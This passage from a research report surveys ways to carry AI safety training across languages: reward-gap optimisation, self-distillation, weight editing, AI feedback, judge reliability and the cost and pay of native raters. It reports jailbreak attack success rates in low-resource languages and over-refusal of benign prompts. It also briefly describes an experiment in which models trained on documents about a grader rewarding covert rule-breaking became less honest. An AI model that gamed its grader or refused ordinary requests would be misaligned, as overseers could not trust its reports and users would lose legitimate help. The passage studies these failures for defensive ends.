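The models improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. But every model got worse at maths, and Olmo began refusing about a fifth of the benign prompts. The paper suggests that the general instruction data mixed into the training may have caused some of the maths loss. If so, a lab with better data could avoid that part of the loss.

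### Using the English model as the target

Ordinary DPO trains on whatever preference pairs it gets, including badly translated ones. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, instead used the model's own behaviour in English as the target. Their method, multilingual reward gap optimization, starts by measuring how much more likely the model is to give a safe answer $y_w$ than an unsafe answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$:

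$$RG = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. On 100 translated examples, the average gap for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. In English, a typical token of the safe answer was therefore about 4.9 times ($e^{1.58}$) as likely as a typical token of the unsafe one, compared with 1.05 times in Swahili. Attacks on the model with these prompts succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% in Swahili.

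Training makes the gap in the new language resemble the English one by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\,RG^{\text{new}} - RG^{\text{en}}\right)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|h^{\text{en}} - h^{\text{en}}_{\text{ref}}\right\|^2\right]$$

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. If $\beta$ is 1, gaps of 0.05 and 1.58 make the first term about 2.3. That term falls to zero when the gaps match. The second term penalises changes to $h^{\text{en}}$, the model's internal state after reading an English prompt, to preserve its English abilities.

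Zhao and colleagues needed only 100 English preference pairs, which they translated with Google Translate into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They tested the model on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts and their hand-made translations. An attack counted as successful unless the model gave a meaningful refusal, so a gibberish reply counted as a success for the attack. For Llama 3.1 8B, their method cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 10.8% in Swahili and from 49.5% to 12.4% in Bengali. With DPO on the same pairs, the rate was 37.1% in Swahili and 22.9% in Bengali.

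Dividing by length was essential because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals, which distorts the comparison. Without the division, the average success rate across languages was 45.1% instead of 6.0%.

The MPO paper justifies using English as the target by arguing that safety guidelines are universal principles. That argument is reasonable for bomb-making. For a local harm, such as the one in the prompt about the Badjao, the model may have no strong preference for the safe answer even in English, and MPO would then copy that weakness into Filipino.

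The consistency loss used by Bu and colleagues (2026) has a similar limitation. As Lemofouet and colleagues describe it, the method compares the model's internal representations of the same content in different languages and penalises the model when those representations point in different directions. It needs no example answers in the new languages, and the review reports better transfer across languages and tasks. But a phrase can be harmless in English and threatening in Hausa, and pulling the two representations together could make the model miss the threat.

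### Self-distillation, step by step

MPO still needs a safe and an unsafe answer to every prompt in every language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only the harmful prompts and their translations.

The method uses two copies of the same model, the student and the teacher. If the prompt is in Bengali, the student gets only the Bengali text, while the teacher also gets the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Across ten languages, this extra help cut the attack success rate of Llama 3 8B on MultiJail from 21.2% to 3.8% before any training. Training then teaches the student to respond like the teacher without the help, so users don't need to supply an English translation.

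In the version that did best on Llama 3, each training step works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to the Bengali prompt.
2. At each position in that answer, both copies give a probability for every possible next token.
3. The lab adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays frozen.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\tilde{w}_t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x, x^{\text{en}}, c, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

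where $x$ is the Bengali prompt, $x^{\text{en}}$ its English version, $c$ the instruction, and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, out of $L$ tokens. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities $p_S$ are from the teacher's $p_T$.

Take a position where only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. The teacher gives them 90% and 10%, and the student 20% and 80%. The divergence is

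$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 1.36$$

If training raises the student's probability of refusing to 80%, the divergence drops to about 0.04.

The weight $\tilde{w}_t$ makes some positions count more than others. It is the product of two numbers, rescaled so that the weights average 1 over the answer. The first is close to 1 when the teacher is confident and close to 0 when it spreads its probability evenly over its 32 most likely tokens. The second is 1 minus the student's probability for the teacher's most likely token. In the example, the two numbers are about 0.91 and 0.8, so the product is about 0.72 before rescaling. The most heavily weighted positions are therefore those where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, which is often where a refusal begins. The weighting lowered the success rate on Llama 3 only from 3.3% to 2.0%, so most of the benefit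 came from the teacher's extra help.

Qin and colleagues trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali prompts from XSafety and tested in ten languages. XSafety is a set of 2,800 prompts, and professionals proofread the translations twice. The table shows the attack success rate for Llama 3 8B on MultiJail, again counting gibberish as a failure of the model.

| Training | Bengali | Javanese | Swahili | Average of ten languages |
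|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 39.4% | 69.5% | 21.2% |
| DPO | 1.6% | 6.7% | 53.3% | 8.4% |
| MPO | 22.2% | 22.2% | 14.9% | 11.8% |
| Self-distillation | 2.2% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

Javanese and Swahili were not in the training data, so their improvement is good evidence of transfer. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed. MPO did much worse here than in its developers' own tests. It even increased the rate in Bengali, although it halved the rate on a second set of prompts. Researchers often get better results from their own method than from a rival's, so a lab should try both methods on its own model.

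Self-distillation worked less well with Qwen 3 8B in Swahili, where the rate fell only from 94.9% to 67.6%. Just 6.7% of the answers were actually unsafe, and another 61% were meaningless. In one example, the model's English reasoning identified the request as harmful, but its Swahili answer was nonsense. A lab can transfer the decision to refuse, but the model also has to be able to write Swahili well enough to express it.

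### Editing the weights directly

The technique that needs the least work from native speakers involves no training. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) calculate a change to the model's weights that makes certain neurons respond to a harmful Bengali prompt as they would to an English one. Li and colleagues had already shown that turning down 36 neurons made a model less toxic in many languages.

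They first find "safety neurons", whose activity differs clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They record how these neurons respond to harmful prompts in English, and call the shortfall in the other language $D$. The change to the weights, $\Delta W$, is the one that minimises

$$\left\|X_{\text{harm}}\Delta W - D\right\|^2 + \gamma\left\|X_{\text{safe}}\Delta W\right\|^2 + \lambda\left\|\Delta W\right\|^2$$

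$X_{\text{harm}}$ holds the inputs that reach these neurons when the model reads harmful prompts in the new language, and $X_{\text{safe}}$ holds the inputs for harmless prompts. The first term closes the shortfall, the second limits the effect on harmless prompts, and the third keeps $\Delta W$ small. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between them. Because every term is a square, a formula gives the best $\Delta W$ directly. The team also restricts $\Delta W$ to a low rank (a few independent directions), which made little difference to the results.

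The tests covered small models, of up to 7 billion parameters, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. The edit reduced unsafe answers in most cases but often left many. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 98 of 313 harmful Bengali prompts unsafely before the edit and 60 after it. MPO alone reduced the number to 25, and MPO with the edit reduced it to 11. In Hebrew, the edit made both Llama models slightly worse, with unsafe answers rising from 39 to 46 for the larger one. The edit takes few resources, but it looks more useful as an addition to training than as a replacement for it.

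### Do these techniques remove the need for native raters?

The last three methods need no native preference data, but labs may still need native raters if the tests would have missed the methods' failures.

| Technique | Languages tested, with English | Test prompts | Main judge of the answers | Part played by native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya red-teaming | 6 | Native-written, plus translations of the English ones | GPT-4 | Wrote prompts and judged a sample of answers |
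| MSafeTemp | 60 | Translated templates, some with local names | Guard model | Native or fluent speakers rated a sample of prompts |
| MPO | 7 | Translated from English | GPT-4o | Verified the MultiJail translations |
| Self-distillation | 10 | Translated from English | GPT-4o | Verified the MultiJail translations |
| Sparse weight editing | 8 | Machine-translated from English | Guard model | None reported |

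All three methods that don't use native raters' preferences thus worked on translated English prompts. That is good evidence that they reduce harms English speakers would recognise, but it doesn't show much about whether they reduce local ones.

Results from MSafeTemp suggest that a test without local names would miss roughly a quarter of the failures. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed, prompts with local names and plain translations got unsafe answers about equally often, but on different requests. Only 40% to 45% of the requests that produced a failure did so with both kinds of prompt, and about 45% of the rest failed only with local names. Localising a prompt doesn't automatically make it a stronger attack, since prompts with local names were less likely than plain translations to get unsafe answers from most of the leading models. Even this test can include only the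 local details that a language model was able to put on a cultural card.

The choice of judge matters even more. In the Aya project, native speakers rated a sample of the answers GPT-4 had judged. They found 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 found 30.8% harmful. After SFT and DPO, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. By both sets of ratings, training cut the share of harmful answers roughly in half. GPT-4 was therefore a fair guide to whether the method worked, but not to whether the model was safe enough to release, because native speakers still found almost a third of its answers harmful.

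Qin and colleagues also had people check their AI judge, GPT-4o. Five annotators reviewed 1,956 answers and agreed with it more than 97% of the time. But the annotators, who had professional-level English, read Google translations of the answers, so they couldn't notice a harm that the translation had removed. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this check did not directly validate the answers in their original languages.

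Benign prompts need native judgment as well. In 600 judgments across 11 languages, safety experts who spoke the language natively or fluently agreed with 91% of MSafeTemp's "harmful" labels but only 65% of its "benign" ones. Some prompts labeled benign could be harmful in a particular context. The figures are rough because each language had only one or two experts. But if they are close to correct, some refusals that the dataset counts as wrongful were justified, and a lab training on it may be teaching its model to answer requests it should decline.

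Fairly little work remains for native speakers. The Aya team got its training data from 100 native prompts per language, and a lab could add a few hundred answers for native speakers to judge. A handful of people with the necessary local knowledge could probably do this.

The lab would have to repeat the checks whenever it retrained the model. More training on Swahili text, the obvious remedy for Qwen's broken Swahili, can weaken a model's refusals. In the experiment that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, training on harmless data weakened refusals even when the languages were made up, which suggests that learning to connect new words with meanings can itself interfere with earlier safety training. It therefore makes sense to teach the model the language first, then do the safety training, and only then ask native speakers to judge the finished model.

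## Can AI feedback replace human raters, and what does each cost?

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. The lab gives the model a prompt, two answers and a written standard, asks which answer meets the standard better, and trains on the model's choice as it would on a person's. Researchers who extended English safety training to other languages mostly used AI judges to test the result. With AI feedback, the judge also produces the training data, so its mistakes can end up in the finished model.

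### From written principles to labels

Anthropic introduced the best-known version of the method in *Constitutional AI* in late 2022. Its researchers wanted to train a harmless model without any human labels for harm. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles and trained the model in two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers told the same model to list what was harmful about its answer and then to rewrite it, using a principle drawn at random. In the new answer, the model called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers had the model make four successive rewrites for each prompt, then trained a fresh model on them.

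In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model then read both answers and a principle, set out as a multiple-choice question with options A and B. The researchers turned the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" into a label:

$$p_A = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

If the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, the label for A is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Graded labels like this worked much better than all-or-nothing ones, probably because they record how close the choice was. The rest of the process is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

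The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the comparisons. Crowdworkers judged the model trained with it significantly more harmless than one trained on human harm labels, and it almost never gave evasive answers.

That comparison was somewhat biased against the human labels, which Anthropic had collected under older instructions that favored evasive answers. Anthropic then told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer answers that weren't evasive, so some of the improvement came from better instructions. But AI feedback has a clear advantage when instructions change, because a lab can edit a principle and relabel everything without hiring raters again.

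### What labs use now

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models. It replaces the earlier list of principles with a long explanation of the values Anthropic wants the models to have and why. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models use the constitution to generate training data, including conversations where it might be relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. These rankings serve the same purpose as comparisons made by human raters.

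OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reinforcement learning trains the company's models to reason at length before they answer, and that this helps them follow its written policies. In June 2026, OpenAI reported on reinforcement learning that rewards traits such as honesty and fairness in realistic conversations about subjects like health and law. People still contribute, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card lists human trainers and researchers among the sources of its training data.

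Developers of open models are more specific. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lists Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 as models trained on answers written by other models and scored or ranked by an AI judge. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used no judge, and instead paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's was better.

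Melikidze's team, based mainly at ETH Zurich, also reduced the number of judgments a lab needs. Their software collects answers from 30 open models, estimates each answer's score and how uncertain that score is, and sends the judge two answers that probably differ a lot in quality. The method matched or beat earlier ones with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. The team used an AI judge throughout, so it is unclear whether the method would save as much of human raters' time.

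### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues at Georgia Tech compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They used SFT and then DPO to train three open base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to hold helpful conversations and to summarise Reddit posts.

The $1.30 figure for a human example comes from an earlier Anthropic project, which paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations as random personas and gave two answers to the last message. Qwen 3 32B then compared the answers 32 times, in random order, and the answer that won the majority of comparisons was marked as better. The whole process cost $0.0102 per example for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, with over 98% of the money spent on judging.

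| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic helpfulness examples |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

The team measured quality by win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which another AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. Most of the helpfulness gains from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. The best human dataset, HelpSteer3, made little difference at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. The team tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up well before $13,000.

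On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, but its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human examples, and it took about 6,000 to recover.

Human data also varied widely in quality. One dataset inferred people's preferences from Reddit votes, and training on it made all three models less helpful.

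Mixing the two sources didn't help either. The researchers spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data, and on average no mixture beat the better source alone. But synthetic examples are so cheap that spending just 5% of the budget on them bought nearly seven for every human one. The researchers did not test adding a few hundred human examples aimed at cases the judge gets wrong, a test that would be more relevant to a lab worried about local harms.

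Two of the researchers checked the judge that calculated the win rates by labelling 50 comparisons for each task themselves. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries the judge's figures were 78% and 66%, and the people's was only 60%. Some agreement happens by luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

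$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two people agreed on helpfulness 80% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.58 because chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement. The judge's kappas with them were 0.43 and 0.50, so it agreed with each person nearly as well as they agreed with each other, although with 50 comparisons each percentage could be off by more than ten points.

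The study provides little evidence about safety in other languages. It measured helpfulness and summarising in English, and a model can become more helpful without getting better at refusing dangerous requests. Evaluating with an AI judge may also favour models trained on AI labels, since the AI that labelled the training data and the AI that judged the results could both prefer longer answers, for example. The two came from different developers, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. On the other hand, the synthetic data came from models that are small by 2026 standards, and stronger models might raise the level at which such data stops helping.

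### How reliable are AI judges in other languages?

Several studies compared AI judges with native speakers. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs of answers. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) had 18 bilingual annotators label 3,000 answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal, and compared their labels with GPT-4o's. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemma 4 31B to decide whether a model had refused a request, and a native speaker of each Indian language reviewed 320 of its decisions.

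| Study | What the judge decided | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Which answer is more helpful | English 0.43 and 0.50 |
| *Who Pays More for Safety?* | Which answer is better | English 0.66, Chinese 0.65, Korean 0.63 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Whether an answer is safe | 0.63 on average across languages |
| Garg and colleagues | Whether the model refused | Hindi 0.91, Tamil 0.85, Telugu 0.56 |

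The task matters as much as the language. Recognising a refusal in Tamil is easier than choosing the more helpful of two English answers. Garg's reviewers could see the judge's decision before giving their own, which probably raised their agreement with it. Within single studies, though, agreement was about as good in Korean and Chinese as in English, and much worse in Telugu than in Hindi.

In the available tests, AI raters match human raters less well in African languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that three AI judges usually agreed with people more than 85% of the time on whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation, but notably less often in Igbo. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages generally gave language-tutoring answers higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, and the gaps were larger in Yoruba and Zulu.

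The largest disagreement appears in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), where an AI judge marked and classified passages in AI-generated stories. In Hausa, it assigned the same categories from one run to the next about 91% of the time. But the passages it marked almost never matched those that people marked, scoring 0.08 for exact matches on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.20 with credit for partial overlap. People also disagreed with one another a good deal on this task, so the low score is not entirely due to the judge. Still, the result shows that a judge can be consistent and differ from native speakers.

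Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether a judge's verdict depends on the language of the answer. They gave five models correct answers in parallel translations, covering 25 languages in all, and found an average kappa between languages of about 0.3. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because kappa can be very low when nearly all verdicts are the same. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers and its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time, yet its kappa was 0.14.

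The inconsistency was more serious on maths problems in ten languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, where GPT-4o's verdicts on the same correct answer differed between two languages roughly a fifth of the time. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it. These models are now old, but *When Languages Disagree* (2026) still reports accuracy between 49% and 74% for its basic judge on six multilingual datasets.

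Researchers often fail to check AI judges in the languages where checking is most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) found 650 papers on AI judges, of which only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of those 33, 23 compared the judge's ratings with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language, sometimes only English. Three papers used AI judges in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba, without any such comparison.

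### The work left for people

With AI feedback, people no longer have to compare thousands of answers, but a few people still have to write the principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Amanda Askell with most of the text and names 16 outside commenters, including a Catholic bishop. Several Claude models also gave feedback and drafted some passages. For the earlier constitution, researchers chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and recommended that a wider group redevelop them and adapt them to where a model is used. A lab abroad can copy Anthropic's 2026 text for any purpose without asking permission, but someone who knows the country's laws, medicines and ethnic tensions would still need to add to it.

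People also have to check the judge in every language the lab covers. When both judged the original model's answers in the Aya project, native speakers found almost twice as many harmful ones as GPT-4 did. The check is more useful if reviewers can't see the judge's verdict and some of the prompts are written locally. Doğruöz's team also recommends recording who the reviewers are and how well they know the language and the subject, because people who speak the same language can disagree about what is acceptable.

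Finally, people have to settle the hard cases, which may be few. Garg's Telugu reviewer disagreed with 68 of the judge's 320 decisions, but 46 of those came from four prompts. A native speaker could have removed two-thirds of the disagreement by deciding how to treat those four. But hard cases don't explain all the disagreement. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", overall kappa rose only from 0.64 to 0.67.

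### What 50 languages would cost

A lab that wants 10,000 comparisons in each of 50 languages needs half a million in total. Human data was competitive at 10,000 examples in the helpfulness test by Banerjee's team.

| Source of the comparisons | Cost of each | One language | 50 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | $0.0102 | $102 | $5,100 |
| Crowdworkers, at Banerjee's estimate | $1.30 | $13,000 | $650,000 |
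| Raters paid $50 an hour for ten comparisons | $5 | $50,000 | $2.5 million |

The $50 rate is the median of 3,262 advertised rates in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), as of 5 December. That median includes specialist jobs. Some language jobs on the site offer only $11 to $15 an hour, which would cut the last total to between $550,000 and $750,000. Ten comparisons an hour is an assumption, but a reasonable one for long answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters averaged 419 seconds per comparison, or 8.6 an hour. At $50 an hour, a price of $1.30 would require a comparison every 94 seconds, which is plausible only for short, simple answers.

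Companies that train frontier models could easily pay any of these sums. A well-funded start-up or a government language programme could probably find $650,000, but few university groups could. Almost any organisation able to train a model could pay $5,100. Most labs don't need 50 languages, though, and a lab that serves only one would pay $13,000 to $50,000 for human comparisons, which a university might cover with a research grant.

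The human totals leave out recruitment, guidelines, training, the data vendor's fee and any repeat rounds as the model changes. They also depend on there being enough suitable raters in every language. The AI total is based on other languages needing no more tokens than English. Amharic and other languages that tokenizers split into many fragments would cost more, but even if every language needed four times as many tokens, the total would be only about $20,000.

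A larger omission is the cost of checking the AI judge. If one native speaker, paid $50 an hour, reviewed 320 decisions in each language, as in Garg's study, at a rate of ten an hour, the reviews would cost $1,600 per language and $80,000 for all 50 languages. That is almost 16 times the price of the AI labels, but only about 3% of the $2.5 million.

Labs may also get more training data from each hour of human work. In an experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, raters chose the better answer and also marked the passages they disliked, which took only 9% longer than choosing alone. A model then rewrote those passages one at a time, and each rewrite gave another pair to train on. One comparison produced about ten pairs, and people preferred the resulting model to one trained on ordinary comparisons. At that rate, half a million pairs would need about $300,000 of rater time. But the experiment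 used only 277 annotated answers, and the method wouldn't work in a language that the model writes badly.

### Do borrowed judges spread one lab's values?

A lab that uses another developer's model as a judge also adopts that developer's idea of a good answer. In the survey by Doğruöz and colleagues, 26 of the 33 papers used OpenAI's GPT models as judges, and 10 used only those models. If labs choose judges for training in the same way, one company's blind spots could spread to models in dozens of countries.

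Human raters also make mistakes, but different people make different ones, so some cancel out. A single AI judge tends to repeat the same mistake for every lab that uses it. Taking 32 votes from one judge, as Banerjee's team did, removes random errors but not consistent ones like those in the Hausa stories. AI judges also tend to overrate text from their own model, a particular problem in languages that only a few models can write.

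OpenAI found that reinforcement learning made a model more sensitive to its grader's preferences but changed its sensitivity to other parties' preferences much less. The researchers also trained the model on documents describing a grader that rewarded either honest admissions of failure or covert rule-breaking, and the model's honesty in later tests depended on which behaviour the documents described as rewarded. This is only indirect evidence about borrowed judges, because the experiment concerned information about a grader, not labels from another company's model.

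However, human preference data isn't neutral either. Comparisons by American crowdworkers reflect American judgments, and nobody can read 100,000 of them and work out what values they add up to. *Constitutional AI* gives this as a reason to use written principles. A lab in Nairobi that disagrees with a principle can rewrite it and relabel 10,000 pairs for about $100. If the lab downloads an open model to use as the judge, no foreign company can change or withdraw it later.

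But rewriting a principle changes only the judge's instructions, not its knowledge of Hausa or of dangerous local products.

Without a borrowed judge, many labs would realistically have only English preference data or none at all. AI feedback is probably better than either in Korean or Hindi, where judges have agreed well with native speakers. The case for AI feedback is much weaker in Igbo or Hausa, and Shen's experiment showed that a reward model can do no better than guessing in such languages. A lab working in one of them could rely on its model's English refusals at first and spend the $1,600 on testing the judge before training on any of its labels.

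## Are there enough skilled raters, and how reliable are they?

Labs that train on human preferences need thousands of hours of rating, and labs that switch to AI feedback still need native speakers to check the AI judge. By late 2026, supplying these people had become a large industry. It has grown by recruiting experts in subjects such as law, medicine and programming, so its size is weak evidence of how many people could judge safety in Hausa or Telugu.

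### The shift from crowds to experts

The American data vendor Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The news site The Information reported the figure from a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises its report in Chinese. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that develop foundation models, and Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, twice its value a year earlier.

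Data vendors used to employ big crowds for simple labelling, but labs increasingly want help with legal reasoning, medical analysis and complicated code. Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruitment tool, now hires lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with PhDs to judge model answers in their own fields. Its rivals include Scale AI, Handshake AI and Surge AI, which specialises in RLHF and expert preference data.

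Riley puts Mercor's network at more than 5 million experts. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million in those six months. At $50 an hour, the median advertised rate on AITraining.jobs, that would buy about 8.2 million hours, equivalent to some 7,900 people working full time, or less than two hours from each person in the network. The 5 million are therefore mostly people Mercor could call on, and the figure doesn't show how many would be free, suitable or still interested.

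It is unclear how much of this money pays for safety work. Mercor's reported revenue isn't broken down into safety and capability work, and many jobs involve both. For example, a doctor who checks a model's advice about drug doses is making the model both more useful and less dangerous.

The limited evidence suggests that the newest spending goes mostly toward making models more capable. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at frontier labs, newer labs and start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated settings, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model attempts tasks and usually gets an automatic grade. The first environments were for mathematics and coding, and those for office work are now growing quickly. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled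 data, now sell environments too. Because the interviews were about environments, they would have missed most of the ordinary rating of answers for harm.

Labs pay well for some safety work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $90 an hour for red-teaming and safety jobs open to US residents on 4 December 2026, the same as for maths and science. Medians on individual platforms ranged from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. These rates show that there is demand for the work, but not how many hours buyers pay for.

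### What raters earn in different languages

Advertised pay is much lower in some languages than in others. Outlier, the platform through which Scale AI hires freelance raters, offers up to $20 an hour in *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?*, $11 in *Fluent in Malay?* and $7.50 in *Fluent in Gujarati?*. It also offers Telugu speakers up to $7.50 in *Bring Your Voice to AI Training*. Scale AI's *Bengali language Expert* (2026) offers up to $7.50 as well, although Bengali has over 270 million speakers, according to the ad. An older Outlier ad, *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, offered up to $40 for Japanese.

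Other employers pay differently. The AI company xAI offers tutors in Telugu and Punjabi $35 to $45 an hour, according to Inference Jobs' *Language Tasks Jobs*, and the site's *Language AI Training Jobs* lists the same range for Tagalog, Thai and Japanese. Prolific, which recruits people for research, advertises up to $30 for fluent Japanese speakers. A Swahili job reposted in ResumeGeni's *Swahili Language Specialist* pays $8 to $65, depending on experience, expertise and location, with a master's degree or PhD preferred.

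| Language | Employer or platform | Workers' location | Advertised hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | Outlier | India | up to $7.50 |
| Telugu | xAI | worldwide | $35–45 |
| Bengali | Scale AI | India | up to $7.50 |
| Malay | Outlier | Malaysia | up to $11 |
| Japanese | Outlier | Japan | up to $40 |
| Japanese | Prolific | Japan | up to $30 |
| Tagalog, Thai | xAI | worldwide | $35–45 |

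xAI's lowest rate for Telugu is almost five times Outlier's highest. The difference can't come from a shortage of Telugu speakers, since both employers want the same language. The xAI job also lists English and is open to people anywhere, while Outlier's is for people in India. Pay varies greatly between platforms even when location matters less. Among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

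All these figures are rough because they are advertised rates, often maximums, from different dates, and some of the jobs involve recording speech. AITraining.jobs may earn a commission when people sign up through its links, and its *AI Training Coding Jobs* page (2026) lists no hourly rate for 54 of 350 coding jobs.

Still, they help refine estimates of the cost of human preference data. At ten comparisons an hour, 10,000 comparisons take 1,000 hours. In Telugu, wages would total $7,500 at Outlier's maximum rate and $35,000 to $45,000 at xAI's rates. If the vendor kept a third of the price, as Mercor does, the lab would pay about $11,000 or $53,000 to $68,000, respectively. A lab that can recruit in India itself has a cost advantage.

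### Languages with few listed jobs

Swahili has tens of millions of speakers, but the marketplace OpenTrain AI had only two openings on its page *Remote AI training jobs for Swahili speakers*. Both were for mental health or child psychology experts, and each listed about 19 languages, so neither was specifically for judging Swahili answers.

OpenTrain AI has also advertised for native or near-native speakers of 54 African and Arabic varieties, including Hausa, Igbo, Twi, Amharic and Kamba, to annotate images with text. The ad shows that a vendor thinks it can find speakers of Kamba, one of the languages in which Shen and colleagues found safety training least effective, but it doesn't show that any lab has paid them to compare answers or label harm.

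Job boards measure demand, so a missing ad may mean only that no lab is hiring. A lab needs few people. Outlier reports that most of its contributors work 5 to 10 hours a week. At that pace, 10 to 20 people could finish 10,000 comparisons in ten weeks. If three people judged every pair, the lab would need 30 to 60. A language as widely spoken as Hausa surely has 60 speakers who could learn to do this.

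It is harder to find people who also know the local law, medicines or slang, have time to spare and are willing to read abuse. Marivate (2026) argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that many low-resource languages have exceptionally few people who know enough to check a model's answers for safety and cultural fit. Early projects sometimes had one annotator per language. As datasets multiplied between 2019 and 2022, critics in the field worried that a small pool of multilingual academics was doing much of the annotation.

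Marivate, who works at the University of Pretoria and has long taken part in African language projects, presents this as a critical review of selected work. It contains no headcount of raters, and its evidence comes mostly from Africa. It does give figures for how few languages have datasets or models:

| Region | Languages, approximately | Covered | By what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,144 | 64 | a major language benchmark |
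| Africa | 2,144 | 20 | a regional language model |
| Southeast Asia | 1,300 | 36 | the SEACrowd collection |
| South Asia | 800 | 29 | the IndicGenBench benchmark |
| The Americas (indigenous) | over 1,000 | fewer than 25 | benchmarks taken together |

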